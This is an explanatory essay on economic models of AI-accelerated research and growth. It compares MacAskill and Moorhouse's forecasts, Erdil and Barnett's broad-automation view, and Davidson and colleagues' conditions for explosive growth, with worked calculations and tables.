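Here g is the initial growth rate of technology and R is the final level of effort as a multiple of its starting level. If λ = 1, β = 3.1, technology initially grows at 1% a year and effort rises 600-fold, then k is 0.64, the right side is about 30, and A is 3.0, a level that technology would otherwise take about 110 years to reach. With the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, the same 600-fold rise produces only 71 years of normal progress. The table shows how many years of normal progress would occur in the decade if effort rose by more.

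| Rise in research effort over ten years | λ = 0.75, β = 2.4, 1.25% start | λ = 1, β = 3.1, 1% start |
|---|---|---|
| 600-fold | 71 | 110 |
| 100,000-fold | 176 | 255 |
| 10 million-fold (their conservative case) | 280 | 392 |
| 100 trillion-fold (their aggressive case) | 660 | 890 |

In the conservative case, AI reaches parity just as power shortages stop training runs from growing, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Each year, computing power for running models doubles and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient, so effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. (At one point the paper gives the low end as ten billion, but the yearly rates multiply to ten million.) MacAskill and Moorhouse find that technology would then rise about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress. The formula above gives 33-fold and 280 years, probably because they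 calculated one year at a time, which gives about 48-fold.

These corrections hardly affect the conclusion. With their values and a smooth rise, a full century takes about a 2,700-fold increase in research effort, or 2.2-fold a year for ten years after parity. If the number of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year and research kept its share of them, the chips would be enough without any gain in efficiency. The 100,000-fold row shows the conservative case with the weaker link between training and running costs, and still gives well over a century.

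Diminishing returns of the size economists have estimated therefore do not refute the argument, but they do make its result insensitive to very large differences in research effort. The aggressive case has ten million times as much research effort as the conservative one and yields a little over twice as many years of progress. Like the thousandfold jump in the previous section, the calculation also applies β far outside the range of the data used to estimate it.

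### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The argument so far counts only thinking as research effort. Much research also needs laboratories, pilot plants and people to run them, and some needs time, as when doctors wait to see whether patients in a drug trial survive. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise their estimate of the increase in thinking needed for a century of progress in a decade from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. In their conservative case, thinking increases ten-million-fold, so they think that much progress, or far more, is more likely than not.

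The extra factor of ten comes from a second equation, which splits research effort into thinking C and physical inputs P:

R = C^0.7 · P^0.3

The exponent 0.7 is the share of American research spending that pays for labour. If P stays fixed, a 600-fold rise in R requires a 9,300-fold rise in C, about 15 times as much as before, so the tenfold allowance is a little low. The conservative case still easily meets the requirement, because ten million times the thinking produces 79,000 times the research effort and about 170 years of progress.

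This equation has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which means that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. Suppose instead that the elasticity is 0.5, with the same weights:

R = 1 / (0.7/C + 0.3/P)

With P fixed at 1, research effort cannot exceed 3.3 times its starting level, however much thinking is done. Even if it reached that ceiling on the first day, the decade would produce only about 18 years of normal progress. A 600-fold rise in R would require at least 180 times as many laboratories and experiments. The tenfold allowance therefore resolves the objection only for people who already accept that thinking can replace experiments without limit, which sceptics deny.

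In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse test a different limit, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell. Some experiments must wait for the results of others, so adding more researchers at the same time might help less and less. Here, each tenfold increase in effort adds a fixed number of percentage points to the growth rate of technology. Starting from 1.5% a year, ten million times the effort raises growth to 19.6%, if research does not also get harder as technology advances. They concede that the case then "no longer seems clear", especially once research does get harder. With their own β of 2.4 restored and effort rising smoothly, the decade yields about 35 years of progress.

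They are optimistic because they expect AI researchers to use scarce equipment well. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing each one and analysing its data. AI systems could also search existing data for missed results and replace some experiments with simulations. Physical inputs would not stay fixed either, because companies would move people into laboratory work and later automate it with robots. In the second equation above, though, better design helps only if it makes one experiment as useful as many, and nobody knows how many experiments one could replace.

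The best example for this view is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, which MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate would have taken laboratories millions of researcher-years. But AlphaFold replaced only one kind of experiment, and its field had unusually good data because laboratories had spent several decades measuring the structures it learned from. Knowing a protein's shape is also not enough to predict how it behaves in the body.

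AI researchers tend to expect a large acceleration in technological progress, but not an immediate one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of what they think would follow once machines can outperform people at every task. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would become dramatically faster within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty. These are opinions about the speed of research after full automation, so they cannot settle how much experiments will matter, but the gap between two years and thirty is consistent with experiments causing substantial delays.

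### What a century of progress would contain

In another reply to the problem of experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest fields do not determine its speed. They say a century of progress could happen in a decade even if medicine and high-energy physics made none, provided that mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology moved fast enough.

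This is correct as arithmetic about an average, but the fast fields would have to improve very quickly. The calculation requires technology to grow by 12.5% a year across the economy. If half of the economy does not improve at all, the other half must improve by 25% a year, which amounts to two centuries of progress in ten years. If the fast fields improve only a tenth of the economy, that tenth must make a thousand years of progress in the same ten years.

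The weights in the average also change. Suppose that people spend half their income on software and half on care for the elderly, and always want the same amount of software for each hour of care. The cost of producing software then falls to a twelfth, while the cost of care stays the same. With the original weights, average productivity rises 3.5-fold, a century's worth. But the cost of the two together falls only from 1 to 0.54, so people can afford about 1.8 times as much of both, and no further progress in software could bring this to 2. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a note that a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive if demand for its product responds little to price. Their example is farming, which makes up less than 1% of US GDP after huge gains in productivity.

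Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "a century of progress". In the calculation, it means a hundred years of TFP growth. In the body of the paper, "technological progress" also includes scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. A decade of mathematics could contain a century of intellectual progress but produce far less than a century of TFP growth. The estimate of β would not apply to mathematics alone, because it describes the whole economy.

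Their list of achievements since 1925 shows how much depends on this. A century of only reasoning and simulation might have produced Gödel's incompleteness theorems, game theory, linear programming, cryptography and the theory of computation. It would not have produced penicillin, jet aircraft, nuclear power, high-yield crops or the contraceptive pill, because people had to grow, build or test these. Living standards would have risen far less.

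The forecast is most plausible in a narrower form. Fields that need few experiments could make a century or more of progress in a decade, while fields that depend on slow experiments would speed up by an amount nobody can yet estimate well. Technology as a whole would advance by a century in that time only if the fields that depend on slow experiments also sped up a great deal.

### Why the economy would follow later

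A complete design for a better power station produces no electricity until someone builds the station. Research can run ahead of the economy because people can know how to make something before it is widely made. In the century calculation, A therefore has to stand for the technology that people know how to use, not the TFP that statisticians record in the same year.

Human institutions add to the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to technology advancing at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They mention that the American regulator's committee met on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice. Such a notice period would stay the same even if drugs improved, unless a legislature shortened it.

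MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the acceleration in research to be followed by an "industrial explosion", in which machines build more machines with less and less human labour. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, two Forethought researchers divide this explosion into three phases. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, which can begin before capable robots are common. In the second, robots and automated factories can make copies of themselves. The third is atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical technology that would assemble products by guiding individual molecules into place.

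The first phase limits how soon the second can start, since people must build the first generation of robots and the factories that make them. High-tech factories and power stations usually take one to three years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in ten months. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, new factories usually take 10 to 12 months in China and more than two years in most Western countries. In the most comparable past cases, such as mobilisation for the Second World War, a surge in demand made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. The same acceleration would double the output of established types of robot every 10 to 16 months.

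For the second phase, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer two rough estimates. In the first, automated factories can build an equal number of new factories in two years. If three quarters of them do so while the rest make other goods, the total doubles about every two and a half years. The second estimate considers a robot that costs $100,000 and replaces a worker earning $50,000 a year. Because the robot works around the clock, it does about five times as much work, worth $250,000 a year, and costs perhaps $25,000 a year to run. It pays for itself in about six months, so reinvested earnings could double the number of robots twice a year. This estimate assumes that wages for such work stay constant as robots multiply, but large numbers of robots would push them down.

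Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses better data, drawn from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and related tables of the equipment and buildings each one uses. He adds the robots and chips that would replace human workers. He calculates that if such an economy reinvested everything it made, its output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If it reinvested only half, its output would double every 20 months. Binder assumes the production methods of 2017 and no new inventions, so his estimate does not depend on the century calculation. It does require AI that can do the full range of human work, including physical work.

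Today's economy has few of the machines this would need, so growth would start more slowly. Binder finds that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

Some researchers think much faster growth is eventually possible. Binder's figures come from existing industries, but MacAskill and Moorhouse reason from fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs and can double their total mass in less than a week. They infer that industry might eventually double in days or weeks. The flies show that physics permits fast replication, but they build themselves from ready-made food, while a factory needs mines, refineries and chip plants.

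Together with the century calculation, they suggest that research would not stay far ahead for long. Suppose that AI reaches parity and becomes able to run an automated economy in the same year. On the conservative path, research completes about 47 years of normal progress in the next four years. Because normal progress is slow, this raises A by only 80%, while electricity generation doubles. Later in the decade, technology on this path doubles about every 1.4 years, which is no faster than Binder's automated economy. The gap would be widest in the first few years, when laboratories would already have new designs but builders would still be working on the first factories.

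Research would have a longer lead only if something held industry back after AI had transformed research. Robots might prove much harder to build than software researchers, so the two would not arrive in the same year. Governments might also restrict automated factories, although Binder doubts that they could do so everywhere, because any country that allowed the factories would soon be far richer than its neighbours.

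Neither forecast is of GDP. MacAskill and Moorhouse define the industrial explosion as growth in manufactured goods, buildings and infrastructure, and warn that GDP could behave differently as fast-growing sectors become cheap and shrink as a share of spending. Binder declines to convert his results into GDP because any conversion depends on prices, which would change drastically in an economy where machines make almost everything.

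## The view that the economy will speed up before research does

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to transform ordinary work before research. They argue this in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), written for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. They disagree with the heads of three leading AI companies (Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind), who have all ranked faster science at or near the top of the benefits they expect from AI.

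Erdil and Barnett forecast that AI systems will take over more and more tasks across the economy over several years or decades, mainly because companies keep adding computing power. Economic growth will rise as this happens. They expect research to speed up greatly only when AI can handle the messy parts of real jobs, and by then many people will already have lost work to it. Even after AI takes over research completely, they expect most of the further acceleration to come from ordinary work, such as building the facilities that experiments need.

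People who hold this view accept that a technology that automated all research and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But they claim that the same technology would add more through its uses outside research.

### How much of past growth came from research

The argument starts with American growth from 1988 to 2022, when labour productivity (output per hour worked) rose by about 1.9% a year. Official figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics divide this growth into capital deepening, changes in workers' skills, and total factor productivity (TFP). The table uses Erdil and Barnett's estimates to split TFP further, and assigns whatever is left over to skills.

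| Source of growth | Points a year | Share of labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Private research | 0.2 | 10% |
| Public research | 0.2 | 10% |
| Other TFP growth | 0.4 | 21% |
| Capital deepening | about 0.95 | about 50% |
| Workers' skills | about 0.15 | about 8% |

Research contributes 0.4 points, half of TFP growth but only a fifth of labour productivity growth. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the other TFP growth to better management, practice on the job and the spread of known methods between firms.

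The estimate for public research comes from *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). Fieldhouse and Mertens examined every major postwar change in the research budgets of five federal agencies, isolated those that were largely unexpected, and tracked productivity for up to 15 years afterwards. Increases in nondefence research raised business productivity, most clearly after 8 to 15 years, but defence research had no clear effect. Erdil and Barnett used an early version of the paper, in which public research accounted for a quarter of TFP growth. In the December 2025 version, the share is a fifth, which lowers the total for research only from 0.4 to 0.36 points.

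A bigger problem is that the figure for private research counts only the benefits that spill over to other firms, as the Bureau explains in *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. If one company's discovery helps a rival to develop a second drug, the figure includes the rival's gain but not the first company's own return. The Bureau advises users to consider both. Another of its series, available in the Federal Reserve's FRED database, measures how much research capital per hour worked adds to labour productivity. This contribution ranged from 0 to 0.6 percentage points a year between 2020 and 2024 and averaged about 0.26. If that was typical of the whole period, research accounted for about a third of labour productivity growth.

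Research also causes some of the capital deepening. On a balanced growth path with a labour share of 0.6, 0.4 points of TFP growth eventually produce 0.67 points of growth in output per worker. If the direct returns are also included, research would account for more than half of the 1.9%. Erdil and Barnett's estimate of a fifth is therefore low, because they define research's contribution narrowly.

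They support it by comparing spending. American firms and governments invest about $5 trillion a year in capital, and firms spend about $1 trillion a year on private research. Capital also contributes five times as much to growth as private research does. But firms set their research budgets by the returns they expect for themselves, while the 0.2 points that research contributes to growth consist entirely of returns to others, so the match may well be a coincidence.

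### Where an additional worker adds most

Erdil and Barnett estimate what more labour or more research would add, which past shares do not show, by comparing output elasticities, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1%. The elasticity for labour is about 0.6, and they put the elasticity for research at about 0.12, a fifth as much. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply about 0.3 for research, since their λ/β is 0.32. Erdil and Barnett think this is too high because it attributes all TFP growth to research, but even 0.3 is only half the elasticity for labour. They add that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and conclude that AI will create the most value where people's total earnings are now highest.

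However, the elasticities compare equal percentage increases, and a 1% increase in research takes far fewer workers than a 1% increase in all labour. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That would roughly double the number of researchers in the world. In ordinary jobs, the same 10 million would add only 6% to the American labour force of 165 million and raise American output by about 3.6%.

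Doubling research effort would eventually raise technology by 25% if the elasticity is 0.32, or by 9% if it is Erdil and Barnett's 0.12. With λ = 1, β = 3.1 and technology initially growing by 1% a year, the gain from research would reach 3.6% after about four years, or later if new ideas spread slowly. After that, research would be the better use of the 10 million. So while AI workers are scarce, a society that can wait gains more by assigning them to research. Ordinary work has the advantage once there are enough AI workers to multiply both kinds of labour many times over.

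The elasticities may also change. If an input becomes very cheap, its share of income stays the same only when the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. Trammell and Korinek also cite Ekerdt and Wu's estimate that λ/β would be about 0.6 without the decline in researchers' average ability. Copies of one AI system would avoid this decline, so on that estimate the elasticity of research would equal that of labour.

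### The social return to research

Research can account for a small share of growth and still have a large return on each dollar, because countries spend little on it. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine that the United States skips one year of research and then carries on as before. It saves 2.7% of a year's GDP. In every later year it is 1.8% poorer than it would have been, because it reaches each level of technology a year late. With a discount rate of 5%, a permanent loss of 1.8% has a present value of 36% of a year's GDP, or about 13 times the saving.

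This calculation attributes all growth to research. Each dollar still returns about $3 if Erdil and Barnett's 0.4 points replaces 1.8. Jones and Summers adjust their figure downwards for delays and for growth from other activities, and upwards for better health and for benefits to other countries. ITIF (2021), an American think tank on technology policy, reports that Jones and Summers's result is about $5 after conservative corrections. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate annual returns of 140% to 210% for nondefence public research. These figures are averages over past research, and the next dollar could return less.

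Such returns are strong evidence against the claim that research would not be the most valuable use of AI for society, but weaker evidence against the forecast of where companies will use it. As Erdil and Barnett point out, most of the benefit from research goes to people other than the firm that pays for it. A firm that replaces its clerks with AI keeps much more of the saving, at least until its competitors do the same. Private companies could therefore automate offices first even if automating laboratories would do more good.

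The benefits of research also arrive slowly. In the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking and science, Congress authorised increases in public research. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) calculate in *The Social Returns to Public R&D* that fully funding these increases would raise American productivity by 0.2% to 0.4% after seven years or more.

### Whether AI will learn research last

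Erdil and Barnett's forecast also depends on the order in which AI learns to do different jobs. They argue that research takes much more than reasoning, because researchers also operate equipment, coordinate with colleagues and keep long projects on course. By the time an AI system can do all of this, it should already be able to do most other jobs.

To test this, they took the 14 tasks that O\*NET, an American survey of occupations, lists for medical scientists. They judged that six, including writing articles and applying for grants, need only abstract reasoning, which they define as purely linguistic, logical or mathematical ability. Only one of the five most important tasks, standardising drug doses and procedures, qualified. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, label the tasks of 12 research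 occupations, and again found that much of the work requires physical presence or complex use of a computer.

The labels are guesses by the authors and a language model, not measurements of what AI systems can do. Some are debatable. For example, teaching laboratory procedures counts as pure reasoning, but planning a study does not. Medical scientists also do more hands-on work than mathematicians or programmers.

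Even if every label is right, the test doesn't compare research with other work. Nurses, electricians and cooks also need their hands, so research could still be easier to automate than most ordinary work. Trammell and Korinek cite a study by Eloundou and colleagues that ranked 11 groups of occupations by their exposure to language models. Scientists and researchers came first, and technologists second. Exposure means that a model could help with many of a job's tasks, which is far from doing the whole job, but Erdil and Barnett's argument depends on the opposite ranking.

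AI research is the most likely exception to their order. Its researchers work almost entirely on computers, and they can test many ideas by running code, so an AI system that is often wrong can still be useful. AI companies also have strong reasons to automate this work first, because they know it well and pay high salaries for it. Erdil and Barnett reply that a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably keep automated AI research from accelerating for long.

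They also point out that software libraries, laboratory machines and AI coding tools have already automated parts of research without dramatically accelerating science. This is true, but two centuries of automation in factories, farms and offices have not lifted American growth far above 2% a year either. Both kinds of automation were partial, so we cannot use them to judge whether fully automating research would matter more than fully automating the rest of the economy.

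The authors later acquired a financial interest in the question. In April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, in *Mechanize, Inc.*, announced a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI systems, with the aim of automating the entire economy. They described it as a bet that most of the value of AI will come from ordinary labour, and noted that American workers earn about $18 trillion a year. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, the company's first target was software development, which is also a large part of AI research. Fortune reported that Barnett had already left Epoch AI and that Besiroglu, one of its founders, planned to leave. The financial interest matters more for the parts of the argument that depend on the authors' judgement, such as the labels, than for the growth accounts, which anyone can check against public data.

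### Growth without better technology

Automating ordinary work can speed up growth even if nobody invents anything further. If machines can also do the work of the staff, a factory owner who doubles the machines doubles output. Output is then proportional to capital, and Trammell and Korinek show that growth depends on how fast the economy can build more of it:

growth rate = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation rate

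Figures from *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) provide an example. The United States has $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. With GDP at $29 trillion, each worker produces about $176,000 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing hardware for an AI system that can replace one worker would cost about $15,000. If each AI worker used as much equipment as a person does now, $439,000 of capital would produce $176,000 a year, or 40 cents per dollar. With a saving rate of 20% and depreciation of 5%, growth would be 0.2 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3% a year.

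That is hardly faster than today, although it would need no new technology or additional people. With neither, today's economy would gradually stop growing. For growth to become much faster, AI workers have to be able to work with less equipment each. Erdil and Besiroglu use a production function with an elasticity of substitution of 1, in which output per worker is proportional to equipment per worker raised to the power of 0.3. It gives the following results.

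| Equipment per AI worker | Output per AI worker | Output per dollar of capital | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $424,000 | $176,000 | $0.40 | 3% |
| $100,000 | $114,000 | $0.99 | 15% |
| $6,400 | $50,000 | $2.33 | 42% |

The last row shows the mix that produces the fastest growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, with 70% of investment going into AI workers. They conclude that a saving rate of about 20% would be enough for growth above 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth. They do not strongly endorse the result, because the calculation simplifies so much.

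One reason for caution is that an AI worker with $6,400 of equipment could do office work but could hardly build a house or run a steelworks. Even $100,000 pays for only about one industrial welding robot, with nothing left for buildings, vehicles or power stations. Chips also wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings. If they lose a third of their value each year, growth in the table's last row falls from 42% to about 22%. Erdil and Besiroglu say explosive growth looks unlikely at current chip prices if matching the human brain takes ten times the computing power they assume, though they expect chips to become cheaper. Binder's automated economy grows faster than the one in the table's first row, partly because it reinvests half or all of its output.

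Land and minerals would eventually slow this kind of growth, since machines cannot produce more of them. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to land and minerals below 5%. At a share of 5%, output grows 20 times as fast as TFP in the long run, so TFP growth of 1% a year would support output growth of 20% a year. Full automation of production would therefore make each improvement in technology raise output by far more, but research would still be necessary, because growth would eventually stop if technology did not improve at all.

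Automating research alone has a smaller effect in the long run. In Trammell and Korinek's model, it makes research effort grow with the stock of machines rather than with the population, but people still have to produce the machines. With λ/β at one third and a population growing by 1% a year, the long-run growth rate of technology rises only from 0.33% to 0.5%. This supports Erdil and Barnett's ranking of the two kinds of automation, but not their view that the economy will speed up first, because research could go through a period of very rapid growth before that. Trammell and Korinek think such a period could also speed up the development of machines that would automate everything else.

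### What Epoch AI's model adds

Epoch AI's economic simulation, *GATE* (2025), replaces the sudden switch to full automation with a gradual one. Investment pays for chips and for better hardware and software, which increase "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI systems can do a larger share of tasks, and more of them can work on each task. This raises output, some of which is reinvested.

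GATE has an imaginary planner choose how much to invest, rather than fixing the saving rate at 20%. The planner aims to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. Expanding factories or data centres faster costs more, so the economy cannot jump to its final size at once. Users can make the planner uncertain about how much computing power automation requires, or have it underinvest in AI research because it ignores some of the wider benefits. They can assume that displaced workers either all move to the remaining tasks or all stop working.

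GATE leaves out all TFP growth that does not come from AI. Any acceleration in its simulations therefore comes from automation, the investment it attracts and better AI, without faster progress in medicine, materials or energy. The simulations show how the economy could speed up before research in general does, but not that broad automation would add more than research, because research outside AI has no effect on productivity in the model. GATE also does not distinguish between mental and manual tasks, so its simulations do not help to predict whether AI will be able to do laboratory work or office work first.

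## The view that research and the economy will accelerate together

Unlike GATE, another line of models includes all kinds of research and the economy that funds it. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output buys more computers, and the computers do more research. Economists who work with these models argue that this loop could become self-reinforcing once AI does enough of the work, with technology and GDP both accelerating sharply within the same few years.

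### From automated research to infinite output

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) turned this idea into a growth model. It treats research as a set of tasks. Machines took over some of these tasks long ago, such as typing papers, sequencing genomes and solving equations, and AI continues the process.

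The effect of automation on growth then depends on the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If it is below 1, the tasks that people still do limit total research output, and a single round of automation raises the level of technology without changing its long-run growth rate. Growth stays higher only if automation continues. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, automating 5% of the remaining tasks every year concentrates the same researchers on ever fewer tasks, which has the same effect as adding 10% more researchers a year. Dividing that 10% by a β of 3.1 gives technology growth of about 3.2% a year, which is fast but steady. If the elasticity is exactly 1, a single round of automation raises the growth rate permanently. Above 1, growth explodes even without further automation, because researchers were never necessary. Aghion and colleagues consider this last implication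 a good reason to treat an elasticity below 1 as the natural case.

They also distinguish two kinds of explosion. In the milder one, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite on every date. In the other, called a singularity, output becomes infinite on a particular date. If machines do all research and people still do all production, Aghion and colleagues find a singularity whenever β is below 1. Machines grow in step with technology, so a 1% advance brings 1% more research effort, while keeping up the pace requires only β% more. In the US economy β is about 3.1, so the extra effort is far too small to keep up the pace.

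A singularity does not require full automation. Aghion and colleagues show that, with an elasticity of 1, a singularity occurs if the automated share of research exceeds β times the labour share in production. Even with research fully automated and β = 3.1, the labour share would have to fall from 60% to below 32%. Jones has since noted a mistake in the published proof and credits Philip Trammell with a correct one. He also links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

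Davidson (2021) reached a similar mechanism by studying economic history in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. By the estimates he uses, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred.

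Davidson explains this with a loop in which ideas raised output, output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant since. AI systems that could replace people in both production and research would restore the loop, because extra output could fund more AI systems as it once fed more people.

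The historical argument has weaknesses. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, and one curve fitted to the data implies infinite output by 2047. Davidson reports that every economist in the most thorough survey he found gave a 90% chance that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average to 2100, although the survey did not mention advanced AI. He concludes that explosive growth this century is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also plausible because population growth is slowing.

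### Four steps to an explosion

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single stock of ideas with separate stocks for software, chips and all other technology, and lets progress in one field help research in the others. The paper defines explosive growth as growth whose rate keeps rising, whether or not that rate reaches 30%. Davidson now works at Forethought. Korinek, another of the four authors, leads economic research at the Anthropic Institute but did this work at the University of Virginia.

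The easiest way to follow the model is to trace the effects of a 1% increase in the stock of AI workers. That stock is the product of the money spent on chips, the computing power each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the software that turns computing power into work.

In a single field such as software, if AI does all the research and β is 2, 1% more AI workers eventually make software 0.5% better. Better software means 0.5% more AI workers, who add another 0.25%, and so on. The additions shrink each time, so the process dies out after roughly doubling the original gain. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* says that progress accelerates only if doubling the total research input more than doubles the output, which diminishing returns alone can prevent.

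If AI also does all chip research, again with a β of 2, the same 1% of extra AI workers makes both software and chips 0.5% better, and together these improvements supply another 1% of AI workers. The two fields sustain each other, although neither could keep itself going alone. This is the technological feedback loop, in which better technology makes the next round of research more productive.

The third step adds investment. If AI workers also raise the economy's output, and companies spend a steady fraction of that output on chips, the stock of AI workers grows with output too. This economic feedback loop operates even if software and chips never improve.

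Finally, automation may be only partial. If AI can do only a tenth of the tasks in a field, 1% more AI workers add 0.1% to the effort there. The strength of every loop therefore depends on the share of tasks automated, and with no automation, only the familiar, self-limiting loop between machines and output remains.

Adding up the channels gives the condition that Davidson and colleagues derive. Growth is explosive if:

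f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one part of the economy: production of goods and services (Y), software research (S), chip or hardware research (H), and research on all other technology (A). Each β measures how quickly research in that field gets harder, with λ equal to 1. The labour share is 1 − α.

The two terms for research on AI follow from the steps above. In production, a 1% increase in AI workers raises output by f_Y times the labour share, in per cent. The investment that follows amplifies this by a factor of one over the labour share, so the total effect is f_Y per cent. General technology improves by f_A/β_A per cent, and capital deepening amplifies its effect on output in the same way. When the four terms add up to more than 1, each round of the feedback loop produces a larger increase in AI workers than the one that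 started it.

### How much automation is enough

The values come from the estimates in the section on diminishing returns. Let β be 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for everything else, with a labour share of 0.6. If AI did every task, the four terms would be:

| Where AI does every task | Term | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Production | f_Y | 1.00 |
| Software research | f_S/β_S | 1.00 |
| Chip research | f_H/β_H | 5.00 |
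| General research | f_A/((1 − α)β_A) | 0.54 |
| Total | | 7.54 |

If AI automates the same share of tasks everywhere, the total of 7.54 is multiplied by that share, so it passes 1 when AI automates 13% of tasks (1/7.54). If AI automates tasks only in software and chip research, the threshold is 17% of tasks in those two fields. If it automates tasks only in chip research, the threshold is 20%.

Fully automated software research by itself contributes exactly 1, which is the threshold. With a fixed stock of chips, software would keep improving at a constant rate. Its growth would become explosive if β_S were 0.9 and would fade if β_S were 1.1. The range for AI software given earlier runs from well below 1 to well above it, so the condition does not show whether automated software research alone would lead to an explosion.

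The table is also relevant to the dispute about where AI adds most. Ordinary production has nearly twice the weight of general research, as Erdil and Barnett would expect. A fully automated general research sector contributes only 0.54, which is why Trammell and Korinek found that automating research without production has such a small long-run effect. The case for a joint explosion depends on the two fields that make AI workers cheaper, and most of all on chips.

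Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an August 2026 column about the paper, that automating a task in chip research matters about ten times as much as automating one in goods production. With the values above, it matters five times as much as automating a task in goods production and about nine times as much as automating one in general research.

Changing one number at a time shows how much the result owes to chips:

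| Change | Same share everywhere | Software and chip research only | Chip research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| β_A from 3.1 to 5.4 | 14% | 17% | 20% |
| β_S from 1 to 2.5 | 14% | 19% | 20% |
| β_H from 0.2 to 0.5 | 22% | 33% | 50% |
| β_H from 0.2 to 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% |

Making software or general research much harder barely changes the first threshold, but raising β_H to 1 more than doubles it. If λ is below 1, λ/β replaces 1/β in every term, so the thresholds depend only on that ratio.

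A β_H of 1 is a stress test rather than an estimate, because it would mean that chip research effort had grown as fast as chip density, by 35% a year, when the number of researchers grew by about 7%. Chip density is also a better measure here than in a model of GDP, because twice as much computing power supports about twice as many AI workers. But a β_H of 0.2 is probably too low. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that progress in chips has required growing amounts of capital as well as labour, and a count of researchers leaves out their increasingly expensive equipment. Density also differs from computing power per dollar. A threshold between 13% and 28% seems a fair reading of the evidence if the rest of the model holds.

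Even 13% would be a lot of automation. With an elasticity of 1, the automated tasks keep the same share of spending however cheap AI becomes. If AI does 13% of the work in production, and labour, including AI, earns 60% of income, almost 8% of GDP would go to AI labour. In the United States, this would be about $2.3 trillion a year, not counting AI used in laboratories.

Growth would speed up well before the threshold. Suppose the numbers of human workers and human researchers grow at the same rate, and AI does the same share f of tasks everywhere. Then output on a balanced growth path grows (1 − f)/(1 − 7.54f) times as fast as it would without AI. This multiple is about 1.5 when f is 5%, 3.7 at 10% and 9 at 12%. It reaches 2 at about 7%, close to the 8% that Davidson and colleagues report for a doubling of growth. The last few percentage points of automation before the threshold therefore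 raise growth far more than the first few, and small errors in measuring f would produce very different forecasts.

### What speeds up first

The condition determines whether growth explodes but not when. Just above the threshold, each round of the feedback loop adds only slightly more than the last, and output could take many decades to diverge. Davidson and colleagues fit a simulation to recent trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. The four terms then add up to 1.33, of which software contributes 1 and chips 0.25, and the simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

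A rough version of this calculation shows the order in which things speed up. Initially, software efficiency triples each year, computing power per dollar grows by 35% and general technology by 1%. The stock of chips starts out growing 3.3-fold a year, a fixed share of output pays for new chips, and the number of people stays constant. With these round figures, the singularity comes a little sooner, after just under five years. The table gives instantaneous growth rates, so 110% means tripling within a year if the rate holds.

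| | Growth rate at the start | After two years | After four years | Level after four years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 110% | 550% | 2,700% | over 10 trillion |
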